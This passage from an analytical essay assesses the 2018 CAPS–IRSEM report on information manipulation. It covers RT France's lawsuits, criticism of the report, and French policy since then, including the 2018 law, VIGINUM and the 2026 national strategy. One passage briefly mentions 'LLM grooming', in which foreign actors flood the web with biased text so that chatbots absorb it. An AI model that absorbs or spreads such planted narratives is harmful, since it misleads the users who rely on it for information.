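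The report argues that authoritarian governments would find it hard to misuse the French approach because it rests on the rule of law. But a government can give a law the same title without providing for independent judges. Recommendation 23 acknowledges that "illiberal forces" will use the issue to push restrictive laws. The report dismisses the worry about pluralism as "a bogus accusation", arguing that its proposals promote good content and censor nothing. Yet recommendation 12 comes with a long extract from Macron's plan, under which courts could order the deletion of content and block websites.

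These replies also leave it unclear whom the authors were speaking for. They had said the opinions were theirs alone, but here they write about "our response" and promise that "France will remain vigilant".

The report handles the polemical arguments better. Some critics complain that the BBC, CNN, Al-Jazeera and France 24 behave just like RT. The report answers with its earlier distinction between influence and manipulation, and adds fabricated facts, false translations and fake experts as signs of manipulation. That is the right test, although the report only asserts that all four channels pass it. The charge that it blames Moscow for everything is mostly unfair, since it had earlier warned against doing that. Other critics say it takes citizens for fools. It replies that people are free to form their own opinions and that the aim is to help them think critically. That reply is reasonable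 for the education measures, but less so for the exclusion of RT.

The last objection is that France used propaganda in its colonies. The report leaves this to historians, which avoids the objection. People in Africa may well judge French warnings about manipulation by France's record there, and the Goma cartoons drew on that kind of memory.

### Moscow, RT and the courts

The report went online on 4 September 2018, and RT France published an article about it the same day. According to Jeangène Vilmer, in *Case RT France v. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer*, RT France published six more articles and aired several broadcasts by 8 September. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian embassy and Russian senators also attacked the report. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said that France was stirring up "Russophobic sentiment" to justify limits on free speech, according to a rebuttal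 by EU vs Disinfo.

Sputnik took its complaint to the OSCE on 11 September. In *Нападки на Sputnik и «Россия сегодня» в США и Европе* ("Attacks on Sputnik and Rossiya Segodnya in the US and Europe"), its communications director, Petr Lidov-Petrovsky, quoted recommendation 19 in a long list of grievances. He also complained that American law made Sputnik's radio announce that its programmes came from a foreign agent, which he said kept listeners from judging them objectively. Sputnik is an interested party, but this is a reasonable point against the authors' view of registration as mere transparency, since even an accurate label can put people off.

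Jeangène Vilmer saw the Russian reaction as coordinated. The one day on which RT France published nothing was 7 September, and he counted this as a sign of "perfect synchronization" because Zakharova spoke that day. A single day's silence is weak evidence of coordination, and the people and outlets that the report had criticised had good reason to answer it in the same week, with or without instructions.

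RT France filed two defamation complaints on 3 December 2018. The first was against all four authors and the two officials responsible for the ministries' websites. An examining magistrate dismissed it, the Paris Court of Appeal agreed, and RT France abandoned a further appeal. The second was against Jeangène Vilmer alone, for tweets in which he defended the report and accused RT and Sputnik of frequently inventing facts and falsifying documents and translations. He gave the court a 34-page memo with 70 examples. In May 2022 the court acquitted him, and RT France appealed.

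The judges found that he had enough evidence for what he wrote and had acted in good faith. Such a finding excuses a defamatory remark but does not establish that all of it is true. It still gives the CAPS–IRSEM report's case against RT firmer support than the report itself did, especially as the judges accepted that RT France had distorted a parliamentary report on the Bataclan attack. They refused his request for damages for malicious prosecution.

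Jeangène Vilmer described the lawsuits as an attack by one state on another, and his ministry paid his legal costs because the tweets were part of his job. Yet in September 2018, *Réponse de la représentante permanente de la France à la Russie* (2018), from France's delegation to the OSCE, had called the report rigorous scientific work that did not represent an official position. Both descriptions are defensible, but it is easy to see why RT presented the report as official.

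### The journalists' union

Patrick Kamenka, a French journalist from the SNJ-CGT journalists' union with no obvious stake in RT, also criticized the report over press freedom. He called it "dangerous and worrying" and said the union was preparing an analysis to denounce it. He made the remarks to Sputnik, and a Pakistani news site carried the story (Rizvi, 2018, *IFJ Branch Calls France's Think Tank Report On Media 'Dangerous, Worrying'*). RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, promptly presented his remark as the whole union's position.

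The union's later actions suggest its concern was genuine. On 2 March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned RT and Sputnik. SNJ-CGT (2022) condemned the ban, which threatened the jobs of about a hundred journalists at RT France, and in the same statement condemned a Russian strike on Kyiv's television tower. It objected to a government closing a news outlet, whatever people thought of the outlet's editorial line. Recommendation 19 was far milder than a ban, but it too would have punished everyone who worked for an outlet, including reporters who had falsified nothing.

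### Too much Russia, too little China

*Le Monde* and *Libération* criticised the report's almost exclusive focus on Russia, according to ECFR. *Manipulations de l’information et guerres d’influence* (2018), on the French military blog Theatrum Belli, made a similar complaint, describing China as more insidious than Russia and noting that it got only four pages. Its author, who had worked on influence strategy for the armed forces, also thought that the researchers had ignored military doctrine. The report took its definition of propaganda from a 1965 book, although the French forces had been defining such terms since 2008, often with NATO.

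The same critic objected that recommendation 6 left the initiative to the adversary. That overlooks the cyberattacks in recommendation 10 and recommendation 11, which urges governments to expose dormant bots before anyone uses them. The complaint about China is harder to answer. A focus on Russia made sense for recent Western elections, but the report's title is broader. The report seems to acknowledge this in recommendation 24, which tells governments to look "beyond the Russian prism", yet recommendation 18 asks for research money to go above all to research on Russia.

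IRSEM returned to the subject in 2021 with *Chinese Influence Operations: A Machiavellian Moment*, by Paul Charon and Jeangène Vilmer. Its subjects include a legal case involving the Canadian researcher J. Michael Cole, which Jeangène Vilmer compares to RT France's lawsuits. The 2021 report largely makes up for the 2018 report's having only four pages on China, but it came three years too late to shape the 50 recommendations, which draw mostly on experience with Russia.

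### Readers abroad

ECFR responded favorably to the report and found the forecasts near the end among its most interesting parts. The report predicted that Russia would take more interest in undersea cables and satellites, target individuals, get its messages into mainstream media, and reach Europe through audiences in Africa and Latin America. As an example of personal targeting, it described soldiers in Ukraine who received texts saying that they were surrounded and abandoned. Minutes later, their families got messages saying that the soldiers were dead. The families called the soldiers, and the enemy used the burst of phone signals to work out where to bomb.

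EU vs Disinfo called the study exhaustive and summarised its proposals without criticising any of them. The website was not a neutral reviewer, since the report praises its use of humour and urges governments to send experts to the EU task force behind it. *French think tanks issue 50 recommendations to combat information manipulations* (2018), published by the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, opens with almost the same words as the EU vs Disinfo text, so the two hardly count as separate assessments.

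In Taiwan, volunteers translated the recommendations into Chinese on a web page that anyone could edit. The organisers, 雨蒼, 王美秀 and colleagues, wanted more people to know how to respond to information manipulation, and planned to release the translation free of copyright. Much of the first draft came from Google Translate, and they asked readers to improve it. In one version, the software mistranslated "sanctioned", so the text states that Ofcom approved RT several times instead of penalising it. The project shows that people outside Europe found the recommendations useful enough to translate, but it is not evidence of Taiwanese government policy.

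There is much less evidence that foreign governments or parliaments acted on the report. Jeangène Vilmer wrote in 2022 that parliamentary reports in France and abroad often cited it and that several of its recommendations had been implemented, but he did not name the parliamentary reports or the recommendations. Some of the other citations come from sources connected to the report. Atlantic Council's *Information Defense* (2021) cites it, but Jeangène Vilmer also wrote that study. Chemins de mémoire's *S'informer*, a French government teaching page, lists the report as further reading alongside other IRSEM publications.

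Even a policy that matches a recommendation may have come from somewhere else. The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik went well beyond recommendation 19, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, describes it as a reaction to the invasion of Ukraine. Many of the report's ideas also came from others, including Swedish guidance on telling manipulation from ordinary influence, Finnish planning for "hybrid" threats and a Belgian proposal for a discussion forum. A government that adopted one of these could have taken it directly from the original source. Recommendation 9 is also hard to credit with later policies, because the report acknowledges that most of the states concerned already had a dedicated structure.

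## French policy since 2018 and its debt to the report

Since 2018 France has passed a law against information manipulation, created a service to detect foreign interference and adopted a national strategy. All three resemble measures that Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues recommended. This resemblance is weak evidence that the report influenced French policy, because officials could have had the same ideas earlier or found them elsewhere.

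The table separates measures that were already under way from those that resemble a recommendation but have no documented link to the report. None is labelled as having a link that a source states outright, although the title of the 2018 law comes close.

| Measure | Closest recommendation | Relation to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Law against information manipulation, December 2018 | 12, legislation | Already under way |
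| VIGINUM, July 2021 | 9, a dedicated structure | Resemblance |
| Influence as a strategic function, 2022 | 11, better communication | Loose resemblance |
| Senate inquiry, 2024, and National Assembly report, 2025 | 13, parliamentary inquiries | Resemblance |
| Foreign interference law, 2024 | 12, registration of foreign media | Loose resemblance |
| National strategy, February 2026 | Several, mainly on education, research and platforms | Resemblance |

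### The 2018 law

President Macron announced the law on 4 January 2018, eight months before the report came out, so the report cannot have prompted it. The authors may have influenced its name by promoting their term inside government, though the evidence is their own account. According to Jeangène Vilmer, the National Assembly adopted the law in November 2018 and the Constitutional Council upheld it the next month.

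The law created a fast court procedure. In the three months before a national election, a prosecutor, candidate, party or other interested person can ask a judge to stop a false claim from spreading, and the judge has 48 hours to rule. The claim must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading and capable of distorting the vote. Somebody must also be spreading it deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means.

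During the same period, large platforms must disclose who paid to promote content about public issues, and how much. At all times, they must give users an easy way to report false information and tell the media regulator, now called Arcom, what they are doing to combat it. During a campaign, the regulator can also suspend a television channel controlled by a foreign state.

The strict conditions keep judges out of ordinary political argument, but they also exclude leaks of authentic emails and rumours that real supporters spread on their own. Even a ruling within 48 hours can come too late. If a judge had taken the full 48 hours after the Macron Leaks appeared on Friday evening, the ruling would have come as the last polling stations closed on Sunday.

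Nicolas Roche, who heads the prime minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN), told deputies in March 2026 that the procedure also did not apply to local elections, so nobody could have used it in that month's municipal vote (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 40*, 2026). He expected to ask parliament for changes.

### How VIGINUM began

The government gave its own history of French policy in the *Stratégie nationale de lutte contre les manipulations de l'information d'origine étrangère*, which the SGDSN published on 11 February 2026. In 2018 the state set up a coordination network under the SGDSN. In late 2020 a jihadist murdered Samuel Paty, a schoolteacher, after an online hate campaign against him. At Macron's request, ministries then formed a task force called Honfleur, whose work led to the decree of 13 July 2021 creating VIGINUM.

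The 2018 network looks like the inter-agency task force that the working group behind the report set out to study a year earlier, and the group may have helped create it. But the official history does not mention the group and presents Paty's murder as the turning point.

VIGINUM deals only with foreign digital interference, which the decree defines by four criteria:

- a foreign actor, whether or not a state, is directly or indirectly involved;
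- the claims are manifestly inaccurate or misleading;
- somebody spreads them, or tries to, deliberately, massively and by artificial or automated means;
- the operation could harm the nation's fundamental interests.

An operation has to meet all four. The wording on false claims and artificial spread closely follows the 2018 law, so the drafters probably took it from there rather than the report. That wording is also a better test than the report's loose idea of coordination. The Goma boycott would fail it because the report identified no fake or automated accounts behind the campaign.

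### What VIGINUM can do

VIGINUM's investigators use only publicly accessible data and do not monitor French actors. They can report fake accounts to platforms, publish their findings and supply evidence for diplomatic protests or sanctions. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, and an independent ethics and scientific committee oversee their work.

At first VIGINUM could collect data only from platforms with at least five million monthly users. Roche told the Assemblée nationale that some operations start on smaller platforms, so a revised decree in February 2026 removed the threshold. The decree also let the agency keep data for longer. In May 2026 the Socialist deputy Thierry Sother said that VIGINUM had 42 full-time posts in 2025 against a target of 65, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026).

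One of VIGINUM's main detections is Storm-1516, a Russian operation active since at least August 2023. VIGINUM analysed 77 of its campaigns up to 5 March 2025. Its operators produce fake videos, some altered with AI, and impersonate media outlets. The French government thinks a Russian intelligence service very probably runs it. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, VIGINUM's deputy head, told deputies in May 2026 that Storm-1516 had carried out more than 200 actions against French interests in two years, which is good evidence that the operation is persistent but not that it has persuaded people.

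In setting up VIGINUM, the state was in some respects more cautious than the report. Recommendation 9 proposed a body with a core drawn from several ministries and the intelligence services. VIGINUM is instead a technical service under the prime minister, and its founders did not intend it to be an intelligence service. A separate committee, COLMI, coordinates the ministries. VIGINUM also has the outside oversight that the report neglected, and its reliance on public data rules out the hidden accounts that recommendation 10 would have placed in closed communities.

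### Influence abroad and inquiries at home

In 2022 France's national strategic review made influence a strategic function, alongside others such as nuclear deterrence. The foreign ministry leads this work, which consists of openly promoting French interests to foreign audiences. A 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale distinguishes it from countering information manipulation within France. The CAPS–IRSEM report similarly distinguished legitimate influence from manipulation, but French diplomats were already familiar with influence before the report.

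The ministry's best-known tool is French Response, an account launched on X in September 2025 that answers hostile claims, often with irony. By May 2026 it had over 200,000 followers. The account fits recommendation 11, which urged governments to communicate actively. But Emmanuel Lebrun-Damiens, the ministry's head of communications, told the Assemblée nationale that France had joined a "battle of narratives", and quoted his minister as calling narratives weapons. This is in tension with recommendation 6, which warned against counter-propaganda.

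Lebrun-Damiens also applied the term "information manipulation" to campaigns by authentic accounts without artificial amplification. Before a summit in Nairobi, accounts in English-speaking Africa had insinuated that France was planning neocolonial coups. Even if the allegation was baseless, such a campaign would not meet VIGINUM's criteria. The foreign ministry was again deciding which of its African critics were manipulators, as the 2018 report had done over Goma.

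A Senate inquiry into malign foreign influence reported in 2024. The national strategy explicitly follows it in proposing a lesson on foreign digital interference at the defence and citizenship day that young people attend. The CAPS–IRSEM report has no documented link of this kind.

The foreign interference law of July 2024 created a public register of people who try to influence French policy on behalf of foreign interests. The report had proposed registration for foreign media instead. It took the idea of registration from the United States, and the legislators could have done so too.

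In July 2025 the deputies Natalia Pouzyreff and Marie Récalde delivered the National Assembly's report on influence. They told the Assembly that they had added protecting France's own information space because reducing the country's vulnerabilities had to come first. The SGDSN later consulted parliament on the national strategy, so their work has a clearer route into policy than the 2018 report had.

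### The national strategy

The strategy covers 2026 to 2030 and has 15 objectives. Its plans for media education, research and regular exchanges with platforms resemble ideas in the 2018 report. But these ideas were common by then, and a public consultation had brought in more than 10,000 contributions.

The strategy relies heavily on the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create for society. The government wants platforms to:

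- adapt their recommendation systems and moderate more strictly at election time;
- remove inauthentic accounts and explain how their algorithms work;
- share information in a permanent forum with authorities, researchers and civil society;
- disclose commercial ties to people involved in documented interference;
- stop paying accounts that repeatedly spread misleading information for profit.

Providers of generative AI would also join the forum and explain their practices. The government wants EU rules that would let national authorities impose transparency and other measures on AI services during elections. It is also turning VIGINUM's data team into a centre of expertise on AI and information manipulation. The centre will assess risks and supply tools to journalists and researchers.

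France can't enforce much of this alone. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms, and the country where a company is established is primarily responsible for enforcing many other rules. Under a 2023 EU court judgment, another country can impose its own measures only on a specific service, for a legitimate purpose, and after the home country has failed to act. Roche told deputies that the DSA already contained useful duties but that enforcement was inadequate.

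### Preparing for the 2027 election

The municipal elections of March 2026 were a rehearsal for the 2027 presidential election. VIGINUM and other state services had set up a network to protect the vote, as a deputy recalled in the Assemblée nationale's *Troisième séance du mardi 24 mars 2026* (2026). Officials briefed the parties, gave candidates a guide and published regular bulletins.

They detected at least four large foreign operations. In one, a private company in Israel ran websites and social media accounts against the left-wing party La France insoumise and several of its candidates. Investigators couldn't establish who had paid for it. According to Roche, all four operations had little visibility.

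The government increased VIGINUM's resources in 2025 and 2026. VIGINUM also gained a formal duty to inform the public and an academy to train officials, journalists, teachers and others. Dhiver said in May 2026 that the academy had started work and would officially launch in June. SGDSN's *Viginum* page now has sections on the academy's training and university partnerships.

### How the report's forecasts turned out

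The 2018 report predicted that AI would make bots seem more human, produce convincing fake videos and weaken the protection that language gives some countries. These predictions were largely right. Dhiver told the Assemblée nationale that most foreign operations now use generative AI to produce articles, images, videos and comments aimed at narrow audiences. Foreign companies with links to Chinese or Russian interests run sites that pose as French media and publish masses of AI-translated articles.

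The report's main concern was altered recordings of real people. It described how someone could change a small part of a speech, or release twenty versions to hide the authentic one. Roche was less concerned, saying deepfakes were not especially hard to detect. He thought the manipulation of AI models was a deeper problem, which the report had not foreseen.

Dhiver cited an estimate that about a fifth of French people regularly use chatbots to get information. Foreign actors could try to exploit this by flooding the web with biased text for language models to absorb, a practice known as LLM grooming. She said the practice was still fairly limited and would take a lot of effort. She was more worried about changes made inside AI systems, giving the chatbot Grok as an example, and about autonomous agents that could publish and converse convincingly.

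The report came closer to anticipating autonomous agents. It described Jenna Abrams, a fictitious pro-Trump activist created by the Internet Research Agency, who had 70,000 Twitter followers and was quoted by major newspapers. It predicted that AI would make such characters harder to expose. In May 2026 Dhiver still spoke of autonomous agents more as a coming danger than an established one.

The report's forecasts about Russian methods had mixed results. It predicted more interest in undersea cables and satellites, but VIGINUM's work covers online operations and can't test that. It also predicted more attacks on individuals. Storm-1516 has targeted politicians, although the prediction referred as much to messages sent to soldiers' phones.

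*Information Manipulation* predicted that Moscow would rely less on RT and Sputnik and place its messages in respected media or with people not known to be pro-Russian. Part of this shift happened, but because of an EU ban on the two outlets in 2022, which the report had not predicted. Their audiences then fell sharply and some of their activity became covert, according to VIGINUM's *Guerre en Ukraine*. New operations also appeared. Doppelgänger, one of the best-known Russian operations, imitates respected media instead of placing messages in them. Crude fakes, which the report regarded as a distraction from subtler work, have remained common. Subtler work may also be happening, but it would be harder to detect.

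The report was right to expect more activity in Africa and Latin America. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) described a Russian network that reportedly had 98 operatives by May 2024, in St Petersburg, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Its budget was €7.3 million for ten months. VIGINUM also investigated African Initiative, a supposed news agency with suspected links to Russian intelligence. But The Brussels Times' *French agency denounces Russian disinformation initiative in Africa* reported that African Initiative had attracted little attention and that its sites appeared inactive.

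The report's explanation for the move south has less support. It argued that Russia would use people in the Maghreb and elsewhere to pass hostile messages to relatives in Europe. The plans that Peruchon and Layan describe were meant to displace Western institutions in Africa and influence debate there, which makes African audiences targets in their own right.

"Information Manipulation" correctly predicted that more countries and groups would copy Russia. French officials have since found operations linked to China, Iran, Azerbaijan and Donald Trump's MAGA movement. But the report did not predict the growth of interference for profit, which its definition of information manipulation excluded. In December 2025 a young man in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated video of a coup in France to advertise his video-making services. It drew more than 17 million views.

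### Liberties and results

Roche insists that VIGINUM is not a "ministry of truth", because its staff examine technical infrastructure and foreign actors more than content. This focus is a safeguard, but VIGINUM must still judge truth, because one of the four legal criteria, all of which must be met, is that the claims are manifestly inaccurate or misleading. The planned public register of sites used for interference raises the same issue, since its criteria include whether content is manipulative.

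The February 2026 decree also lets the state collect more data about what people post. Roche replies that the CNIL and the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, approved the decree, which also strengthened the ethics committee. The committee must now publish an annual report, which should help outsiders judge whether these checks work.

Another risk is that other countries will imitate France. Jeangène Vilmer acknowledged in 2021 that most laws against false information came from countries that were not liberal democracies, and that such laws further damaged press freedom where it was already weak. He did not say that any of these countries had copied France, but his list strengthens an objection that the 2018 report had dismissed too easily.

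The far-right Rassemblement national supports VIGINUM but objects to giving the European Commission a larger role in protecting elections. Roche and Dhiver answered that there would be no European VIGINUM and that investigations would remain national, while the EU would help countries share methods and regulate platforms. Arnaud Saint-Martin of the left-wing La France insoumise argued that the DSA had changed little, and asked whether France should threaten to suspend platforms, as Brazil had. Roche did not take up the idea, but agreed that the EU should enforce the existing rules much more firmly.

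*Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen* (2026), by the Haut-Commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, a government planning body, calls VIGINUM essential but "only reactive". Dhiver described its work as active defence, because exposing an operation's infrastructure and reporting its accounts make the next attempt more expensive. Roche likewise gave French countermeasures some of the credit for the low visibility of the municipal operations. That may be right, but weak operations would have had low visibility even without countermeasures.

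The national strategy acknowledges that the effects of manipulation are hard to measure. It then repeats a weak argument from the 2018 report, that hostile actors would not keep investing in manipulation unless it worked. Its better argument is that waiting for complete proof would give attackers a lasting advantage. That is a good reason to expose fake accounts, which takes few resources and restricts nobody's honest speech, but a much weaker reason to block or remove what people say.
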